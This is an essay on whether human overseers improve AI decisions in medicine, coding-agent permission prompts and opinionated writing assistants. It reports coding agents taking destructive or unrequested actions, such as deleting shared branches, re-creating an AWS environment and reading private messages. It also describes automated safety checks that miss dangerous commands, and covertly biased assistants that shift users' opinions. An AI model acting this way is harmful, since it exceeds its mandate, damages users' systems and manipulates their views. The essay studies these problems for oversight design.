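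Dratsch has suggested that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, according to the Radiological Society of North America. That might make a careless doctor examine the scan more closely, but however careful she is, she won't be able to tell that a program's accuracy has dropped from 96% to 50%. If the hospital keeps using the program after such a drop, the hospital should be responsible for the errors that follow.

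Sánchez proposes studying how often doctors override the AI, but warns that a low rate can mean either that they accept everything or that the AI is good. Doctors' first answers, recorded before they see the AI's advice, would be more informative. The doctor in the earlier calculation, who is right 80% of the time, would disagree with a 96% accurate AI in about 22% of cases. If the AI's accuracy fell to 50%, she would disagree in half of cases. A hospital that pooled its doctors' first answers could notice this increase within days, even if every doctor then accepted the AI's advice. Collecting first answers takes time, though, and somebody would still have to find out whether the doctors or the software had changed.

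## Doctor with AI compared with AI alone

Doctors often accept an AI's mistakes, but they also overrule it when it is right. To find out whether their review does more good than harm, researchers have to compare doctors who have AI with the AI working alone. Most studies of medical AI instead compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't, which shows only whether the AI helps the doctor.

A doctor can be more accurate with an AI than without it, yet less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose she is right 70% of the time by herself, and 80% of the time with an AI that would be right 85% of the time alone. This pair lacks complementarity, which requires the two together to do better than either would alone.

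*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that doctors using AI should be compared with unaided doctors, which fits rules that require human oversight. This comparison makes sense for a hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge anyway, but it can't show that the rules are right because it doesn't test AI alone.

### The Swedish screening trial

Some of the best evidence that AI helps doctors comes from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. With AI, the software sorted scans into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

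Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors found after a negative screening result and before the next round. False alarms were equally common with and without AI, and the AI reduced the radiologists' workload.

Interval cancers were only slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it, and the difference could be chance. Together, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, so the AI group had about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.2 fewer found later. Some of the extra cancers might have taken years to cause symptoms, or never caused any.

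The trial is good evidence that radiologists with AI do at least as well as radiologists without it. But it had no group in which the AI read the scans alone, so it can't show whether radiologists with AI are more or less accurate than AI alone.

### When an overseer improves on the machine

A human reviewer makes an AI system more accurate only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor reviews them all, corrects 3 of the 10 errors and, on average, changes 4.5 right answers to wrong ones. That leaves 90 + 3 − 4.5 = 88.5 right answers, slightly fewer than the AI gets alone.

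More generally, let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and s the share of its right answers that she spoils. Then

accuracy together = a + c(1 − a) − sa

and she helps only if c(1 − a) is greater than sa. In the example, c is 30% and s is 5%. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil:

| Per 100 cases | AI right 90 times | AI right 99 times |
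|---|---|---|
| Errors she corrects (30%) | 3 | 0.3 |
| Right answers she spoils (5%) | 4.5 | 4.95 |
| Right answers after her review | 88.5 | 94.35 |
| Share of right answers she could spoil and still break even | 1 in 30 | 1 in 330 |

Even if she caught every error the better AI made, she would do harm overall by spoiling more than one right answer in 99.

The calculation assumes that she overrules both systems at the same rates, but a doctor who knew that an AI was nearly always right might overrule it less. It also counts all errors equally. If the 3 errors she corrected were missed cancers and the 4.5 she introduced were unnecessary follow-up scans, most patients would probably want her to keep reviewing.

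In practice, some doctors who oversee an AI correct many more errors than they introduce. The radiologists in the World Economic Forum article seldom overrode their tool and were usually right when they did. Over 32,000 scans, that works out to roughly 575 wrong answers corrected and 65 right answers changed to wrong ones, which raises accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

A doctor who approves everything the AI suggests is exactly as accurate as the AI alone, so by this measure automation bias does no harm.

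### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations so that they could compare tasks with different scoring.

| People with AI, compared with | Average difference |
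|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| People alone, where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where the AI beat people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI. One group of researchers found both patterns in experiments with the same design, using AIs that were 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, which was still less often than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI.

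Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can hardly distinguish fake reviews from real ones has little basis for overruling software that can. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

In most of the experiments, people chose from a fixed set of options. In the few where they created something, such as a text or image, people working with AI did slightly better on average than either people or AI alone, though that could be chance. A later medical study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, fits this pattern. People rated explanations written for simulated end-of-life cases in intensive care, and gave higher ratings to AI drafts revised by doctors than to explanations written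 by doctors or the AI alone.

Results varied widely between experiments, many participants were students or online workers, and the AI systems are now old. But a review of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern, according to *Generative AI and the clinical encounter* (Fitton, 2026). AI helped clinicians, especially junior ones, but clinicians with AI rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output together with the case than when they judged the case first, which is consistent with the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues.

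There is much less evidence on doctors who use language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten suitable studies and could combine just two on diagnostic accuracy. Doctors with a model were right 1.59 times as often as doctors without one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the figure is almost useless. In studies that also tested the model alone, doctors using it didn't always outperform it.

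*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which fifty physicians worked on up to six written cases and reviewers scored their reasoning. The median score was 76% for physicians who had a language model and 74% for those who didn't. The model, GPT-4, scored 92% alone, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The physicians had the model as an extra resource, and some may never have asked it the right question, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean that they read good answers and rejected them.

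### Groups that vote

One large study did find that doctors and AI combined were more accurate than either alone, but no doctor in it had the final say. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 2,133 written cases that physicians had already diagnosed online. A formula then combined the physicians' and models' lists of likely diagnoses. A diagnosis got one point for first place on a list, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. These points were multiplied by a weight based on how accurate the source had been on other cases.

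Suppose a doctor and two models have equal weights. The doctor's first diagnosis is a blood clot in the lung. One model ranks pneumonia first and the other ranks heart failure first, but both rank the clot second. The clot gets 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 points, and pneumonia and heart failure get one each. The group therefore chooses the clot, which neither model had ranked first.

The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, yet adding a single physician improved the result because people and models made different mistakes. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time. So less accurate answers can still be useful if someone combines them sensibly with better ones.

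It isn't clear how much of this advantage remains. Zöller and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and physicians added least to the best of them. The cases were also written up for teaching, so very common and very rare problems may be missing.

A vote also complicates accountability, because the doctor contributes to the diagnosis but doesn't decide it. Zöller and colleagues suggest giving the group's answer to a responsible physician as a recommendation. That would put a person back in charge, but she could then overrule the group when it was right.

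### The prediction that AI alone will be best

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that doctors may soon make AI's decisions worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they think that language models are already better than doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They predict that AI could work without a doctor in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

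Emanuel and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed. Emanuel and colleagues use Vaccaro's meta-analysis and Liu's review to argue that adding a doctor to an AI that outperforms the doctor does harm. They also point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among experts. Deskilling, in which doctors lose skills by relying on AI, would further widen the gap between doctors and AI.

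In the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel imagines an AI that is right 99.9% of the time and says that doctors correcting it would be more likely to introduce errors than to find them. Such an AI gives 999 right answers for every wrong one, so he is correct unless the doctors would fix its wrong answers at more than 999 times the rate at which they changed its right answers to wrong ones.

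The essay compares medicine with chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and 2005 was the last time an unaided person beat an unaided computer. By 2017, computers alone were better than even the best teams of a person and a computer. (Some doctors still believe the opposite. KevinMD's *The parallel evolution of computer chess and AI in health care* (2025) describes such "centaur" teams as the strongest players.)

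The chess history supports the prediction, but it also suggests that people can remain useful for years after a machine has overtaken them. However, a chess computer has advantages that a medical AI lacks. It has complete information about the board, and everyone agrees on who won. A medical AI may have no record that a patient has stopped taking her pills, and doctors can disagree about which treatment was best.

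Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that models can behave unpredictably, and that some recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better. According to epocrates, they also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors. The Swedish trial therefore doesn't contradict them.

Two of the essay's authors would benefit if the prediction came true. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides online primary care, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check which studies they chose, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. They dismissed a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is fair, but newer models have also replaced several that the essay relies on. Better models should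 strengthen the case for AI alone, but only tests on patients can show by how much.

### Real patients

The physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI often beats doctors when somebody gives it "a curated set of facts". He doubts that patients can supply those facts, because they often don't know which symptoms matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when lay people described the case than when it got a full written summary.

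*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler, who point out that the lay people in the study were describing somebody else's illness. One participant read that a patient had the worst headache of their life but told the AI about a "bad headache". Real patients would probably not make that mistake, though they might make others.

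*AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (Physicians Practice, 2026) reports a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients in an online chat and then recommended treatment. The doctors could see its recommendations before making their own. The AI's recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of cases and the doctors' in 67.1%, so the doctors must have changed many good recommendations for the worse or never read them.

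But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that these were online urgent-care visits for simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary. In 21% of cases, the AI's confidence was too low for it to recommend anything, so a clinic without doctors would have had nothing to offer those patients.

Better recommendations may not lead to better health. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where an AI improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often. This result shows why a high score on written cases isn't enough to justify removing the doctor, although the trial tested clinicians with AI and so doesn't show that AI alone would do worse.

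Unusual patients are another problem for these scores. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that patients often differ from the people in clinical trials because they have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. An 88-year-old might refuse a drug that makes her too dizzy to garden, even though it would probably lengthen her life. A doctor who respects that choice departs from the guideline, and a study that scores answers against the guideline would count the doctor as having changed a right answer to a wrong one.

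So the doctor's s in the formula may be lower than such studies suggest, though how much lower is unknown. Doctors can't assume that all their departures from guidelines are wise. Emanuel and Baker-Butler note that 15% to 35% of older people living at home are prescribed drugs that specialists consider inappropriate for their age.

Much of medicine is also physical. No current robot can deliver a baby or perform most surgery by itself, and Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack shuts the computers down. Wachter compares doctors to doormen, who do more than open doors. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They are right that a doctor's other contributions don't justify letting her overrule better diagnoses, but she could still examine, operate on and comfort patients without that power.

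### Choosing which cases a doctor sees

The calculation looks unfavorable to doctors partly because it is based on them reviewing every case. A hospital could instead send them only the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

Suppose the 99% accurate AI handles 1,000 cases and makes 10 errors. It marks 50 cases as doubtful, and 8 of the errors are among them. The AI is therefore right in only 42 of those 50 cases, or 84%. The doctor from the earlier example, who corrects 30% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers, now has this effect:

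| | Reviews all 1,000 cases | Reviews the 50 doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 3 | 2.4 |
| Right answers spoiled | 49.5 | 2.1 |
| Total right answers | 943.5 | 990.3 |

The doctor does slightly more good than harm, even without getting any better at her job. She would also have more time for each case, so she might correct more than 30% of the errors.

Few researchers have tested this kind of division. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro's meta-analysis assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive but could easily be due to chance. The Swedish trial similarly used AI to decide which scans needed a second reader, although a radiologist still looked at every scan. Zöller and colleagues mention another version, which calls in a second doctor only when the first disagrees with the AI or isn't confident.

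This depends on the AI being unsure about the cases it gets wrong. In the example, it is confident about 2 of its 10 errors, so nobody reviews them. If it were confidently wrong about a whole group of patients, such as those with a rare disease, the doctor would never review their cases. A hospital would therefore still need to check some confident cases, perhaps by choosing them at random and changing the treatment only if a second doctor agreed.

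### The price of having someone answer

Parsons and Rodman think the doctor's lasting role is accountability, which means accepting the risk of a decision and answering for what follows. They add that her accountability is real only if she "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome.

Accuracy and accountability can conflict here. A doctor who approves everything preserves the AI's accuracy, but she hasn't really decided anything. She satisfies the accountability argument's first premise, that a person makes the final decision, but not its second, that the person understands it. A doctor who thinks through each case can honestly answer for it, but if the AI is much better than she is, she may get more cases wrong. When the AI is right 99 times in 100, the doctor in the example adds a net 4.65 errors per 100 patients, which is a large loss of accuracy in return for having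 someone to hold accountable.

Nobody knows how common this situation is in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025 and found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it.

The doctor may not be the right person to answer for the AI's mistakes. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair for a doctor to be sued if an AI they had learned to trust was right the last 20 times and then goes badly wrong. Keeping the doctor in the loop to take the blame would make them a moral crumple zone, and could also make the diagnoses worse.

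A hospital could instead share responsibility for an AI's diagnoses with the provider, leaving the doctor responsible for what she decides with the patient. The hospital can monitor the AI across many patients, and it chooses whether its doctors review every case, a few or none.

Physicians Practice reports that nobody has settled how to divide fault among the practice, the physician and the vendor if a lightly supervised AI misdiagnoses someone. Emanuel himself says that health systems must resolve liability before they can use such AI widely. Until they do, patients have a good reason to want a doctor to be accountable for the decision, even where her judgement makes it slightly less accurate.

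## Programmers approving the actions of coding agents

Reviewing every action is especially hard for programmers who use coding agents, because an agent may ask for approval hundreds of times a day. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that does software work itself instead of only suggesting code. If a programmer asks it to fix a bug in an online shop, it searches the files, edits some of them, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Many of these steps are commands that can delete files, publish private data or change a system that customers are using.

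The usual safeguard is a permission prompt. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. The programmer sees each proposed action and approves or rejects it.

Agents do need checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

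### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports an experiment on how well people review these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. (Approving it did no damage.)

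Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so having them review the commands it let through would have added very little.

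Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people have so much to approve that they stop paying attention. Some of the drop may instead occur because people who click without reading get through more prompts and are more likely to reach 50. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

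The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care what a command might destroy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of the 107 software practitioners who answered its survey questions about permissions said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

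Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without interruption, and it published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated check. An earlier version of the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, so the check probably doesn't score well just by blocking nearly everything. The human figure might well be higher in real work, but it would have to be several times higher to match the check.

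### What an approval rate can't show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. But if nearly all commands are safe, a careful reviewer also has to approve nearly all of them. Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, of which 5 are dangerous. A careful programmer who rejects those 5 and another 25 that are harmless but unnecessary has the same 97% approval rate as a careless one who rejects 30 at random and probably misses all 5 dangerous commands. The only way to tell the two programmers apart is to plant commands for which the right answer is known and check how each programmer responds.

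The steps users take to avoid approval prompts are better evidence of how they feel about them. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One programmer complained in an interview that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

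Even programmers who read the prompt may not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. The programmer has the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer, but little epistemic access.

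Better prompts can help with this. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looked harmless, but the agent had earlier copied the full invoice data into that file.

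| What participants saw | Unsafe requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The extra information takes time to read. At 100 prompts a day, a programmer would spend almost half an hour more with the best version than with the simplest one. Participants still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though half of the requests were unsafe. Staying alert is probably harder in real work, where dangerous requests are rare.

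### Approving plans instead of commands

Claude Code can also show the programmer a plan for the whole task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. People probably judge plans better than individual requests, because a plan describes the work in ordinary language and the programmer knows better than anyone what she wants. She also has only one plan to read, instead of perhaps fifty commands.

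But approval and rejection rates alone can't show whether programmers are inattentive or have good judgement. A programmer may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, or because reading it made her realise she had asked for the wrong thing. The 39% figure suggests that people think about plans before approving them. Researchers would have to plant dangerous plans to find out whether people catch them.

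Some programmers already put much of their effort into planning. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, most of them at one large technology company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers drafted plans with the agent and reviewed the finished work, but rarely watched the agent in between. Several also treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, which is risky because an agent may depart from its plan. A plan can also leave out the harmful detail. "Delete old branches" would be a reasonable line in a plan, but the programmer would have to read the command to find out which branches the agent would delete.

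People who edit an agent's plan can also make it worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 members of the public used an agent built on an older model, GPT-3.5, for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Those who could edit its plans improved one badly flawed plan but spoiled some perfect ones, so average quality fell slightly. Doctors who correct an AI face the same trade-off. Participants who could edit plans were also no better than the others at telling which plans to trust.

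Setting rules in advance didn't help users block unwanted actions in Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action and blocked 60% of those seven. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked only 40%. This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when the agent asked.

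A third group saw only the actions that an automated check had flagged, which included all seven excessive actions. Participants still approved 46% of the excessive actions. A user might welcome some of these, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, so not every approval was a mistake. But participants also approved letting the agent read private messages, which nobody had asked it to do.

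### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing current agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them.

They argue that the programmer has to judge each action, keep track of the plan and foresee what could go wrong, all while trying to get her own work done. The agent produces text faster than she can read it, so she falls back on mental shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it sounds fluent. The agent also does the work that used to keep her skills sharp, a problem Bainbridge warned about in industrial plants. A beginner may never develop those skills.

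Mitchell and colleagues add that this could affect how agents are trained. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. People would then review the agents' actions even less carefully, so their approvals would be an even less reliable sign of success.

The first part of this argument has good support, including Anthropic's experiment. The evidence that programmers lose their skills is weaker, because much of it comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The drop from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, so it can't show a lasting loss. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

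They propose many remedies and want organisations to combine them:

- **Friction:** the programmer records her own view before seeing the agent's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change her mind.
- **Fewer, larger decisions:** the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together.
- **Planted errors:** the employer inserts known mistakes and gives a reviewer who misses them a break or more training.
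- **Rest and practice:** reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly work without AI.
- **Separate roles:** the person who approves the work isn't the one who benefits from getting it finished.

Breaks alone wouldn't be enough, because even fully restored testers would presumably be back at 17%, which is still very poor. Recording an answer first didn't protect the participants in the heart-sound experiment either. Planted errors seem more promising, because they measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, which an approval rate can't show. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of improving the process. Separate roles would help with the conflict of interest, but a programmer working alone has nobody to hand the approval to.

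Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, often partway through a long plan. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They agree with critics that better tools and explanations would help, but point out that an explanation is useful only to someone who still has the skill and energy to question it.

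### When a second AI does the checking

Anthropic has removed the programmer from most decisions about whether to approve a coding agent's actions. In August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check can block the agent's commands. The check receives the programmer's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive and wrong. If it blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the programmer has to approve actions again.

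Suppose auto mode's check lets through a command that deletes a customer database. Nobody approved that command, so the accountability argument fails because its first premise, that a person makes the final decision, is false. With manual prompts, the programmer would have clicked "approve" and could have become a moral crumple zone, blamed for approving a command whose danger most people in her position would have missed. Auto mode spares her that blame but doesn't settle who should be held responsible instead.

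Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that Matthias's responsibility gap also arises with agents, because the user, the developer and the deployer each lack full control over what an agent does. The gap gets worse when several agents work together.

But Anthropic knows the risk, even though it can't predict which command its check will miss next. The check missed 11% of dangerous commands in the experiment, and an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. A company that knows roughly how often its product fails, and makes that product the default, can be held responsible for that decision.

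The programmer's employer can take responsibility for what the agent could access. An agent without access to the customer database can't delete it. Employers can also confine an agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that permission prompts fell by 84% when the agent could act freely inside a sandbox. The programmer is still responsible for what she asked the agent to do, and for where she ran it if that was her choice.

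An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 shows how companies may assign blame. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it decided to delete and re-create the environment. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected". That account may be accurate, but Amazon was responsible for its own access controls and had built the agent, so "user error" puts too much of the blame on the employee.

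Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its testers caught only about one dangerous command in seven, but they weren't protecting a system they cared about. Its engineers also found that when the automated check failed, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes may not mean that it can overwrite the code's history. A programmer reviewing the action herself knows what she meant, which the check has to infer. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

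A check that misses one dangerous command in ten may be good enough for files that the programmer can restore in a minute, but not for a hospital's patient records. If she has only a few high-stakes changes to review each week, she can spend ten minutes on each, provided her employer gives her the time and decides beforehand which changes count as high-stakes. Otherwise, Anthropic's advice mainly gives the company something to cite after an accident, much as Tesla could cite its warnings that drivers must stay attentive.

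In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of practitioners wanted a lasting record of what their agents had done. If nobody saw a harmful command before it ran, investigators will need such a record to work out whether the programmer, her employer or the provider could have prevented it.

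## Writing assistants that change their users' opinions

A programmer who reviews a coding agent's plan can compare it with what she wanted. A writing assistant may weaken that safeguard, because it can change a writer's opinions as she writes. The writer is still in the loop, since she can edit or reject every suggestion and signs the result, but some of the judgement in the text may have come from whoever designed the assistant.

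### Autocomplete that takes sides

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society in one group and bad for society in the other, without telling the writers.

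Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the position it suggested in their sentences. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant, so they hadn't simply let it write for them. The effect was largest among people who hurried, but it also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post.

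The writers then took a survey on whether social media was good for society. Among unaided writers, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had favoured social media. The critical assistant moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Few writers noticed the bias or its effect. Even among those who disagreed with their assistant, only 30% called its suggestions unbalanced, and about 20% thought it had influenced their argument.

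This experiment covered one topic and didn't measure opinions beforehand. Several of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, addressed both problems in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose autocomplete favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, shifted less.

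In the second experiment, 1,097 people whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The attitudes of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of unaided writers did not change. Telling people about the bias, either before or straight after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

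Other researchers have found similar effects with chatbots. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans divide a city's spare funds between four services, discuss the result with a chatbot, and then decide again. Democrats who talked to a secretly conservative chatbot moved an average of 5.7% away from education and 5.5% towards veterans. About half the people who talked to a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but it influenced them about as much as it did the others. The study was too small to rule out that noticing the bias helped modestly.

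None of these experiments shows how long the change in opinion lasts. A brief change matters less than one that lasts for years, unless the person votes or signs something before it fades.

### Assistants that nobody told to take sides

In all these experiments, researchers instructed the AI to favour one side. In 2023, GPT-3 still tended to agree with writers who argued strongly for the opposite view, so Jakesch and colleagues had to repeat their hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant, without such instructions, might therefore change its users' opinions much less.

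The best evidence comes from chatbots. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,523 Americans to three-minute conversations about policy proposals with models that leaned left or right on the topic. Models instructed to argue their side moved people's answers by about 10 percentage points more than the same models without that instruction. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out any effect that reached the minimum size they had set in advance as meaningful.

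*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) had suggested otherwise, finding that neutral voters moved further towards Joe Biden the more a chatbot's answers favoured him. But that was a correlation, so the randomised result deserves more weight. That result still doesn't show whether the same is true of autocomplete, which changed minds more than a list of arguments did and may work differently from a conversation.

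Ordinary AI assistants change what people endorse as their own writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of these versions, and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time.

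Readers who didn't know about the AI thought its paragraphs came from people with more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confidence (by 7.8 points). Most writers had said they didn't want an AI to make them look more extreme. The study measured how readers saw the writers, so it can't show that the writers themselves became more extreme. It does show that people approve slightly inaccurate statements of their own opinions.

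### How a suggestion becomes an opinion

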